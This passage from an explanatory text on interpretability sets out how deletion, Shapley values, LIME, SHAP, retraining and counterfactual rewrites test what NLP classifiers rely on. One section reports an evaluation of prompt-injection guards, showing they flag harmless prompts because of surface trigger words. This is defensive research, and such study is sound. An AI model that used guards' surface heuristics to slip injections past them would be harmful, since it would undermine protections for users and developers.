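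Both measures depend on how many words the group contains, because deleting half of a text usually changes the output, whichever half is deleted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore rank the words by attribution score, take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and average the results.

### Why single deletions miss redundant signals

Customers often make the same point twice. Suppose the complaint detector responds to either of two phrases:

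logit = −2 + 4 × ["refund" or "money back"]

A message with both "refund" and "money back" has a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Deleting only one of the phrases changes nothing, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives each phrase a score of 0, the same as a word the detector doesn't use. Deleting both lowers the probability to 0.12.

The opposite error occurs if the detector requires both phrases rather than either one. Deleting either phrase then lowers the probability by 0.76, so the two scores add up to 1.52, twice the effect of deleting both. Leave-one-out scores can be added up only if each word has the same effect whatever the other words are. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, call this the linearity assumption and note that many tests of explanations depend on it.

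A classifier can also rely on a signal it doesn't need, if other signals carry similar information. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained small networks on tasks such as identifying parts of speech, with each word represented by a ready-made vector of 50 numbers. With the GloVe vectors, setting the 31st number to zero hurt performance far more than erasing any other number in almost every task. When they removed that number and retrained the networks, the 26th became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop. Both numbers are correlated with how common a word is. Deleting the 31st number showed that the original networks relied heavily on it, while retraining tested whether a network could do the task without it.

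### Shapley values

A common remedy for redundancy is the Shapley value, which averages a word's effect over every possible combination of the other words. It comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. If the words are added to an empty message one at a time, in every possible order, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added.

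With the "or" detector, whichever phrase goes in first raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, and the other adds nothing. Each phrase comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.76 / 2 = 0.38. For a text with a set F of n words, the general formula is

φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with w) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of words from F that does not contain w, and |S| is the number of words in S. The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before w.

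In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) studied explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these properties: the values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline; a missing feature gets 0; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features, its value does not go down.

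Even with these properties, the values are not easy to interpret. The "and" detector also gives each phrase 0.38, because here only the phrase added last has an effect. The table compares the measures for "refund" in a message that contains both phrases.

| Measure for "refund" | Either phrase is enough | Both phrases are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (here also comprehensiveness) | 0 | 0.76 |
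| Sufficiency | 0 | 0.76 |
| Shapley value | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The Shapley values alone show that both phrases matter, but not whether removing one would change the verdict. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency distinguish the two detectors, but someone has to choose the group of words first.

### LIME and SHAP as summaries of many deletions

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the classifier on every combination of words in the text. A 20-word text needs about a million runs, and each additional word doubles the number. Practical tools run only a sample of the combinations and estimate the values from the results.

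Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best known, LIME. It explains a single prediction in four steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original text.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, using only a limited number of words. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

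With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a fairly simple classifier took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. For images, the method greys out patches of the picture instead of deleting words.

LIME gives both phrases of the "or" detector a positive score, because some of the copies contain neither. The size of the scores depends on the weights in step 3. If copies with many deletions get very little weight, both scores shrink towards 0, as in leave-one-out. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the original text, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

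Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of weights makes the linear formula reproduce the Shapley values. They called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. For a text of M words, a copy that keeps k of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. In a text of 20 words, a copy that keeps 1 word or 19 words gets a weight of 0.05, while one that keeps 10 gets about 0.000001. Copies that keep nearly everything or almost nothing therefore count most, whereas LIME favours only those near the original.

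SHAP also defines a missing word differently. In principle, it averages the classifier's output over the words that could fill the gap, given the remaining words, rather than closing the gap. That average is hard to compute, so in practice SHAP usually assumes that features are independent, even though words in a sentence depend on one another.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted messages from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but for one message LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. When the headers were removed, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

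### Scoring the scores

Deletion can also test attribution scores from other methods. DeYoung and colleagues compared word rankings based on attention weights, gradients, LIME and random numbers. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much each word's vector contributes to a later one. Gradients measure how quickly the output changes in response to a tiny change in a word's vector. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better) for BERT-based classifiers on film reviews, FEVER (checking claims against a source text) and e-SNLI (a version of the SNLI sentence pairs).

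| Ranking | Film reviews: comp. | suff. | FEVER: comp. | suff. | e-SNLI: comp. | suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The random ranking is needed to interpret these numbers. On FEVER, attention is hardly better than the random ranking on either measure, and on e-SNLI the words it ranks highest are less sufficient than words picked at random. On the film reviews, attention is more plausible than LIME, in that it agrees better with the words people marked as important, but it is less faithful by these measures.

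LIME does best in all six columns, but both measures favor it because they reward scores that predict the effects of deletions, and LIME computes its scores from those effects. Manna and Sett object more generally that such tests mostly measure how similar an explanation method is to the test itself.

A test that doesn't delete words ranks attribution methods very differently. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared attribution scores for English sentences with those for their translations, using multilingual NLI models. They argue that matching words should get similar scores if the scores are faithful. The average correlation was 0.04 for LIME, 0.15 for deleting words one at a time and 0.23 for an estimate of Shapley values, compared with 0.72 for a gradient method.

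That does not show that the gradient method is more faithful. A model might process German differently from English, in which case faithful scores should differ too. The correlation of 0.72 also depends on how the method combines the many numbers it produces for each word into one score. Taking their mean instead lowered the correlation to 0.06. It seems safest to use attribution scores to choose which words to delete next, and to report the effect of deleting them.

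### Shuffling the words

Researchers can test reliance on word order, which deletion cannot remove, by shuffling the words. They run the unchanged classifier on the shuffled text and count how often its answer stays the same. The complaint detector's answer would never change, because it only checks which words are present.

Around 2021, several groups found that much larger models often behaved similarly. In *Out of Order* (2020), Pham and colleagues shuffled the inputs of BERT-based classifiers on several standard language tasks. On many of these tasks, 75 to 90% of the correct answers stayed the same. In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha and colleagues found that NLI models frequently gave shuffled sentence pairs the same label as the originals. For 98.7% of the MNLI examples, at least one shuffled version got the correct label. With three labels and enough shuffles, random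 guessing would also eventually produce the correct one, so that figure is less striking than it looks.

These results are consistent with BERT's failure on the subject-object swaps in HANS, but they do not show that the models were unable to use word order, because order is redundant in most sentences. The words "refund", "want", "a" and "I" can hardly mean anything except "I want a refund", so a classifier may give the same answer to the shuffled version whether or not order affects its answers on other sentences. Pairs such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" are a better test, because they contain the same words and only the order determines who paid whom.

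A changed answer is also ambiguous, because shuffling does several things that could each change the output. It separates words that belong together, such as "money" and "back", moves words to unusual positions, and produces text unlike the training data.

### Trigger words in prompt guards

Prompt guards are classifiers that screen text for prompt injections before it reaches a language model. Prompt injections are instructions planted in the text to override those of the application's developer. Some words are common in these attacks, and a guard that relies on them will also flag harmless texts that contain them.

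Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five guards on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such trigger words, then deleted those words and ran the guards again. The table gives the share of texts each guard wrongly flagged, including its rate on a separate collection of ordinary harmless texts.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless texts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words deleted |
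|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper attributes the gap between the first two columns entirely to the trigger words. But those columns compare different texts, which may also differ in topic, length and style. The last two columns compare the same prompts with and without the words, and they support a different conclusion for some guards. LakeraGuard's false-alarm rate is 49 points higher on the trigger prompts than on ordinary texts, yet deleting the trigger words lowers it by only 11 points. For ProtectAIv2, deletion removes 30 points of a 40-point gap. For Deepset, it removes less than one point, or one prompt out of 113.

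Deepset may still rely on trigger words despite its result. It flagged nearly nine in ten of these prompts anyway, and a yes-or-no verdict hides any change in the score that doesn't cross the threshold. Other features of the prompts may also have been enough for it to flag them, as "money back" was for the complaint detector. The test may overstate ProtectAIv2's reliance on trigger words, because deleting any three words might have produced some of the improvement. Li, Yu and colleagues report that inserting neutral technical terms into harmless prompts did not raise the false-alarm rate as trigger words did, but they give no figures for this comparison.

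### Models that predict their own ablations

Language models can describe what influenced their answers, but these descriptions are often wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ablation results as training data to improve such descriptions. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a hint that named one of the four options at random, such as "Hint: The answer is B". They ran Qwen3-8B with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed and, if so, to what. Then they trained a copy of the model to predict this result from the question and the hint.

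On about 1,400 test questions, the trained copy predicted the result exactly in 83.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed the answer to two thirds of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of similar size, reached 58.1% after the same training on Qwen's results. When the models were trained on Llama's results instead, Llama predicted them 63.8% of the time and Qwen 56.7%.

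Li, Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings, but at least part of the advantage has a simpler explanation. A model can predict what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and working out the question. A copy of Qwen will tend to make the same mistakes as Qwen, while Llama will make different ones. The copy could therefore do well while knowing nothing about how the hint affects it, except that it usually follows hints.

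The predictions also can't be better than the ablations used as training data. If a text contained two hints pointing to the same answer, a model trained on single deletions could correctly predict that removing either one would change nothing, which could lead its user to think that neither mattered. Running the model again without a single hint takes little more effort than asking it to predict the effect, and gives the actual result.

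## When does the effect of a deletion mislead?

Deleting a word and rerunning a classifier shows how its output changes, but not why. Deleting "refund" from "I want a refund!" leaves "I want a !", and a neural network's output may change because the word is missing, because the sentence is broken, or both. A model's output on text unlike its training texts, called out-of-distribution input, may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

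Damaging an input can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a uniform colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New classifiers trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original classifier failed mainly because the damaged photographs differed from those it was trained on.

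Deleting a single word or punctuation mark from a sentence does less harm, but it can still distort a score. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token (a filler that brings texts to equal length) lowered this to 0.890. Replacing it with "a" left the probability at 0.977, so the classifier hardly needed the comma, and the larger drop was a reaction to the padding.

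### Confident answers to nonsense

Deleting words can also leave the output unchanged when it should change. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with input reduction, which deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats these steps as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the most important.

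The reduced inputs were often nonsense. SNLI hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words, and questions about a paragraph to 2.3. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still picked the right answer from the paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's accuracy fell from 81% on the original questions to 32% on the reduced ones. When they had to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they picked the reduced one only slightly more than half the time.

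Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Models are trained to be confident about real texts but never to be uncertain about fragments, so their confidence can stay high after the useful words have been deleted. In one example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph listed practice grounds for two teams. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first, which made the question unanswerable, yet the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. This result probably reveals a fault in the model, since the question was still nearly intact, but the model's answer to "did" is much harder to interpret.

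Some of the SNLI fragments may have carried real clues. People's accuracy on the reduced hypotheses averaged 47% across the three labels, compared with 33% for guessing without reading them. A different model, Decomposable Attention, also made the same prediction on 81% of the fragments. Two models would be unlikely to agree that often because of one network's quirks, so both had probably learned some of the same shortcuts, such as treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

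Nor does input reduction always end in nonsense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied it to a BERT classifier of opinions about particular features of a product or service, and most of the reduced texts it discusses still made sense. (The procedure never deleted the words that named the feature, which must have helped.)

### What an explanation should depend on

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if an experimenter replaces a word and a fixed model's output drops, the replacement caused the drop. They object to the claim that damage to the text, rather than the loss of the word, was the cause. The output might have changed differently in a model trained on text with such gaps, but that training would have produced a different model from the one being tested.

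They argue that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but that on an unfamiliar text it also depends on things the data did not determine, such as the network's random starting weights.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the experimenter replaces it with the mask token, which marks hidden words in BERT's original training, and measures how much the predicted probability falls. The input is then always a lone mask token, which never appeared as an example in the sentiment data. Suppose two training runs both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the lone mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The score of "wonderful" is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

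### Choosing a replacement

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a token:

- cut it out and close the gap
- replace it with the mask token
- replace its vector with zeros
- leave it in place but stop the rest of the network from attending to it
- let BERT suggest words for the gap and average the classifier's output over them

One study removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens from SNLI sentence pairs and SST-2 film-review excerpts, and compared how different ways of removing them affected the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Using the mask token or blocking attention to the removed tokens lowered accuracy least. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. Replacing the tokens with words suggested by BERT often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. The study treats a loss of accuracy as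 a sign that the input is unfamiliar to the classifier, but that is doubtful for BERT's suggestions. If BERT replaces "dreadful" with "great", the sentence reads naturally, but a classifier that labels it positive is marked wrong because the original label was negative.

The replacement rule can also determine which attribution method looks best. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) scored words in four ways, then removed the highest-ranked words one at a time, up to a fifth of the text, and tracked the classifier's confidence. They ran this test once with plain deletion and once with each gap filled by BERT's top suggestion. In the table, lower numbers mean that confidence fell faster, which is supposed to indicate better word scores.

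| How the scores were computed | SST-2, test deletes | SST-2, test fills in | e-SNLI, test deletes | e-SNLI, test fills in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's suggestions | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Plain deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |

In every column, scores computed with the same kind of replacement as the test do best. Scores computed with BERT's suggestions rank first when the test fills gaps and last when it deletes text.

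No replacement is neutral for every model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token and asserts that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. Whether that is true depends on how the model was trained. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison because it never appeared in their classifiers' training data for the task.

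An experimenter can check a replacement rule by hiding passages at random. *OmniTrace* (2026) describes such a check on models that take text, images, audio and video. Replacing every token of a random text passage with the average vector lowered the log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was replaced. That is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by about 0.18. Blank tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, a factor of 0.97. *OmniTrace* concludes that a test with the average vector "measures the damage of the replacement". For audio and video, the two rules gave similar results.

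Some researchers remove words only partly. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which mask each word's vector in proportion to its attribution score. This avoids gaps in the text, but a partly masked vector may be just as unlike the classifier's training data.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). The experimenter scores the importance of every part of each training and test example, removes the highest-ranked parts, trains a new model on the rest, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the scores identified useful information. Because the new model is trained on examples with gaps, the gaps in the test examples are no longer unfamiliar input. In the image experiments, three basic attribution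 methods did no better than random removal.

ROAR measures a retrained model, not the original, as with the retrained networks in the previous section. If a complaint detector uses only "refund" but most complaints also contain "money back", a detector retrained without "refund" can learn "money back" instead, and ROAR then does not show that "refund" was important to the original detector.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to solve the redundancy problem. Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the words, retrains, recomputes the scores with the new model and masks another tenth. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked" to reveal the sentiment, but the next round should find that word too. They summarise the results in one number:

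faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the floor)

The curves show accuracy as more words are masked, and the floor is the accuracy with every word masked. A method that does no better than random masking scores 0.

No method was best everywhere. On SNLI, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 57% for RoBERTa but −14% for an older type of network, for which attention weights scored 37%. On long, repetitive medical records, only the recursive version showed that gradient scores were better than random.

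Masking can also leak the label. The scores measure support for the correct label, so masking removes "bad" from negative reviews but may leave it in a positive one ("not bad at all"). A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can only make a method look less faithful than it is. They also accept that the procedure, which requires many training runs, evaluates a type of model rather than any particular trained model. It therefore can't show an auditor why a deployed filter blocked a message.

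### Training the classifier to accept gaps

A classifier can also get used to the gaps during its ordinary training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts were intact and the other half had a random share of their words masked, from none to all. Accuracy on intact texts did not fall on any of 16 datasets, but training took up to about twice as long and was sometimes unstable on two artificial reasoning tasks.

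Madsen and colleagues also tested the models on fully masked texts, where only the length remains. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse, while those trained with masking met this standard. For partly masked texts, the researchers ran a statistical test that compares a model's activations on these texts with its activations on masked texts held out from training. The partly masked texts passed consistently only for models trained with masking, although passing cannot prove that a text is like those the model was trained on.

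Hase and colleagues had tried a similar approach, adding a copy of every training example with at least half of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between replacement rules.

The new training also changed the results of deletion tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a random search for the most damaging deletions lowered an ordinary BERT model's confidence by 56 points, but by only 32 points after the new training. On SNLI, the ranking of attribution methods by sufficiency, where lower is better, also changed. For the ordinary model, Anchors, a method that searches for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, scored 11.9 and LIME scored 20.0. After the new training,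 Anchors scored 31.0 and LIME scored 27.1.

Feng and colleagues trained their models to be unsure about reduced texts. On SNLI, accuracy stayed at 85.7%, and the average number of words left after reduction rose from 1.5 to 2.2. A question that had previously been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?". Training on texts with words removed at random did not produce this improvement.

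All these methods change the model under study. A detector trained with "refund" often deleted may learn to use "money back" as a substitute, even if the ordinary detector ignored it. This matters to anyone auditing a classifier already in use, though not to a company that deploys the new version. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, reduce the difference for image classifiers by training the altered model to reproduce the original's outputs. That helps, but models can agree on ordinary examples for different reasons. The two BERT models with nearly equal MNLI scores, for example, gave opposite answers on HANS.

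### Filling the gap with a language model

Kim and colleagues' method leaves the classifier alone and repairs the text. BERT suggests words v for the gap left by a word w, and the average output over the suggestions stands in for the output without w:

f(x without w) = Σ p(v | rest of x) × f(x with v in place of w)

In the sentence about great fun, "not" would lower the probability of a positive label to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it barely affects the average.

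BERT often puts the deleted word back. If it gives the original word a probability of p, a share p of the average is the original output, so the word's score can't exceed 1 − p. For example, if BERT fills the gap at the end of "I want my money back" with "back" 95% of the time, the score of "back" is at most 0.05, even for a detector that relies on that word alone.

In one real case that Pham and colleagues found, "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score has to be close to 0 for any classifier. The score stayed close to 0 even when they randomised the classifier's weights. In effect, the method measures what a word adds to its context, which is reasonable to want to know but different from how much the classifier relies on the word.

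The same flaw affects one of Kim and colleagues' arguments for the method. Words that people had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. But many neutral words are easy to predict, so they would get low scores whatever the classifier did with them.

In Pham and colleagues' retraining tests, filling the gap left by a single deletion was never significantly better than plain deletion, and in one of six comparisons it was significantly worse. Filling gaps did help LIME, which deletes about half of the words at a time, although LIME's scores did not agree better with people's judgments of which words mattered. Filling gaps probably helps more when more words are deleted.

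### What deletion sufficiency allows

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that we learn little about an explanation from its passing a sufficiency test, even when unfamiliar inputs cause no problems.

Part of a text is called sufficient if every text that contains it gets the same label. It is *deletion sufficient* if the label stays the same whichever other words are deleted from the original text. Deletion sufficiency therefore concerns only shortened versions of one text, and the whole text always qualifies as its own explanation.

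The complaint detector from the first section shows how uninformative such an explanation can be. It gives "Thanks for the parcel!" a 0.27 probability of being a complaint, so it classifies the message as not a complaint. Deleting words can never add "refund", so every shortened version gets the same classification. "Parcel" is therefore a deletion-sufficient explanation, as are "the" and no words at all. But "The parcel is broken, I want a refund" also contains "parcel", and the detector classifies it as a complaint with a probability of 0.73. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever deletions cannot change a text's class.

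Many practical tests check only one of the shortened versions, the explanation by itself. "Did" scores very well on such a test as an explanation of the answer about Tesla. Selections that score well are easy to find. Hase and colleagues typically tried about 1,000 random selections of words from each SNLI pair and kept the best. On average, an ordinary BERT model was 1.5 points more confident with these fragments than with the full text. When they ran the same search on a BERT model trained on damaged texts, the model was 15 points less confident with the fragments than with the full text. Much of the apparent sufficiency came from the ordinary model's odd reactions to fragments.

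Full sufficiency is often impossible, because no part of the text guarantees the label in every context. For example, adding "not" before the positive review "great" makes it negative, so even the whole original review doesn't guarantee a positive label. In SST-2, 21% of the texts occur inside another text with the opposite label. That share is high partly because the dataset includes phrases cut from longer sentences.

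### What a deletion score can claim

A deletion score supports a claim about one model, one replacement rule and one set of texts. A careful claim might be that in 500 customer messages, masking "refund" lowers a particular detector's probability by 0.40 on average, while masking a random word in the same messages lowers it by 0.05. The second figure is roughly the effect of masking any word. Together, the two figures are good evidence that the detector's output depends on "refund" in those messages. If deleting the words or blocking attention to them gives similar figures, the larger drop is unlikely to come from a peculiar reaction to the mask token.

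The figures don't show how the detector would treat "refund" in other messages, or whether a second detector trained on the same data would rely on it. If masking "refund" had no effect, the detector might still depend on it when "money back" is absent, or it might be overconfident about broken sentences. Changing the message to "I want a receipt!" leaves no gap in the sentence, but the effect then depends on adding "receipt" as well as removing "refund".

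## How do controlled rewrites isolate one signal?

A counterfactual edit rewrites a text to change one signal and keep everything else the same. To test whether a complaint detector relies on politeness, an experimenter could change "Please refund my order" to "Refund my order now" and compare the two scores. Both are ordinary sentences, so the classifier can't be reacting to a gap left by deleted words. But the second message also sounds more urgent, and that urgency might explain a difference in score.

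Replacing a word also avoids an ambiguity in deletion. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two reviews that differ only in their last word, which is "good" in one and "bad" in the other. Deleting that word makes the reviews identical. If the classifier labels the remaining text positive, only deleting "bad" changes the prediction, so "good" appears not to matter, even though replacing it with "bad" would also change the prediction. Ge and colleagues therefore replace the word and measure how far the probability of the original class falls. They search for a replacement that changes the prediction, so their score reflects the effect of the most effective replacement. To measure the effect of a particular change, an experimenter has to choose it in advance.

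### Averaging over many texts

Experimenters make the same kind of edit in many texts and average the differences:

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ with the signal) − f(xᵢ without it) ]

Each pair consists of an original text and its rewrite. Statisticians call the average difference in the classifier's output between the two a treatment effect. As with deletion, the edit as a whole certainly caused any difference in output. But the average is the causal effect of the *signal* only if the edits changed nothing else that affects the output, or if the effects of the unintended changes cancel out across the texts. The average also applies only to texts like those in the sample.

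The direction of the edit also matters. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing a signal from texts that have it and adding it to texts that lack it. The earlier detector responds to either "refund" or "money back". If everyone who writes "refund" also writes "money back", removing "refund" from their messages has no effect, but adding it to messages with neither phrase raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. An auditor needs the effect of removal to learn why the detector flagged certain messages, and the effect of addition to learn what could trigger it.

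### Edits by people

To improve training, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 film reviews while changing no more than necessary (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, 2019). Workers replaced adjectives, put sarcastic quotation marks around praise, and turned "3 stars out of 10" into "8 stars out of 10". They had no reason to change a word like "horror", so when the originals and rewrites are combined, it appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either.

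A linear classifier based on word counts, trained on the original reviews, got 80% of the original test reviews right but only 51% of the rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 84% and 87%. Training on the same total number of reviews, all of them originals, gave 85% and 54%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement on rewrites. BERT did much better when trained only on the originals, scoring 87% on the original test reviews and 82% on the rewrites.

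Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that matter. If they make reviews negative by adding "not worth watching" but leave "superb acting" in place, then "superb" appears with both labels, and the classifier learns to disregard a useful word. The same habit distorts measurement, because the change in the classifier's output reflects only the cues the workers edited.

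*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes contrast sets, which experts create by making small changes to test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. The experts edited examples from ten datasets without consulting a model's outputs, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. For many of the datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

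Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would be consistent on only 66% of sets of four. They acknowledge that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal faults but cannot rule out those that nobody thought to test. A failure also shows only that the model handled a change badly, not how much its output depends on any one signal.

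CheckList, a testing tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrows from software testing. It has three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor".
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the output one way, or at least not the other. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, should not make its sentiment more positive.

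The last two need no labels because they compare the model's outputs with each other. When Ribeiro and colleagues added negative phrases like this one to tweets about airlines, the score from Google's sentiment service rose by more than 0.1 in 35% of the tests.

A classifier can fail an invariance test without relying on the signal that the test changes, because its predictions may be unstable under any edit. A BERT sentiment classifier failed 7.6% of the tests that switched locations, but it also failed 10.2% of the tests that replaced neutral words such as "the" with other neutral words. The location failures therefore don't show that it relied on place names. Placebo edits are meant to measure this general instability.

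Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a collection of restaurant reviews edited to measure the size of an effect. They started from 2,299 real reviews and asked workers to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unstated. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five other people then judged each aspect, and in 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value. Five people also gave each whole review a star rating. The result was 15,089 texts with human ratings to compare with the classifier's.

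The table shows the average change in star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | BERT's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 | +1.84 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.98 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.93 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.72 |

BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, but its reaction to service is almost 50% larger than theirs. Abraham and colleagues still conclude that BERT captured the real effects. The edits are meant to keep the rest of the dining experience fixed, but not the rest of the wording, and many of them changed a large part of the text.

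Abraham and colleagues also used the edits to test methods that estimate such effects without edits. Most did worse than a simple baseline that looks for another real review that already has the desired combination of opinions and takes the difference between the two scores.

### Edits by a language model

Kaushik and colleagues spent about $10,800 in total on workers to rewrite film reviews and NLI pairs. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60. But language models also change things they were told to leave alone, such as typos, which GPT-4o nearly always corrects.

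A rewrite that also changes other features can produce a false effect. Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score texts and are used in training language models. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the first letter. One review went from "It wsa great to see" to "Great to see", and its reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. This comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but GPT-4o had also removed all the review's typos.

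Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite, so that the text again starts with a vowel. For a text that originally had the signal,

effect = f(text rewritten twice) − f(text rewritten once)

Both versions now have correct spelling and score −5.6, so the estimated effect is 0. Over many reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as they added more.

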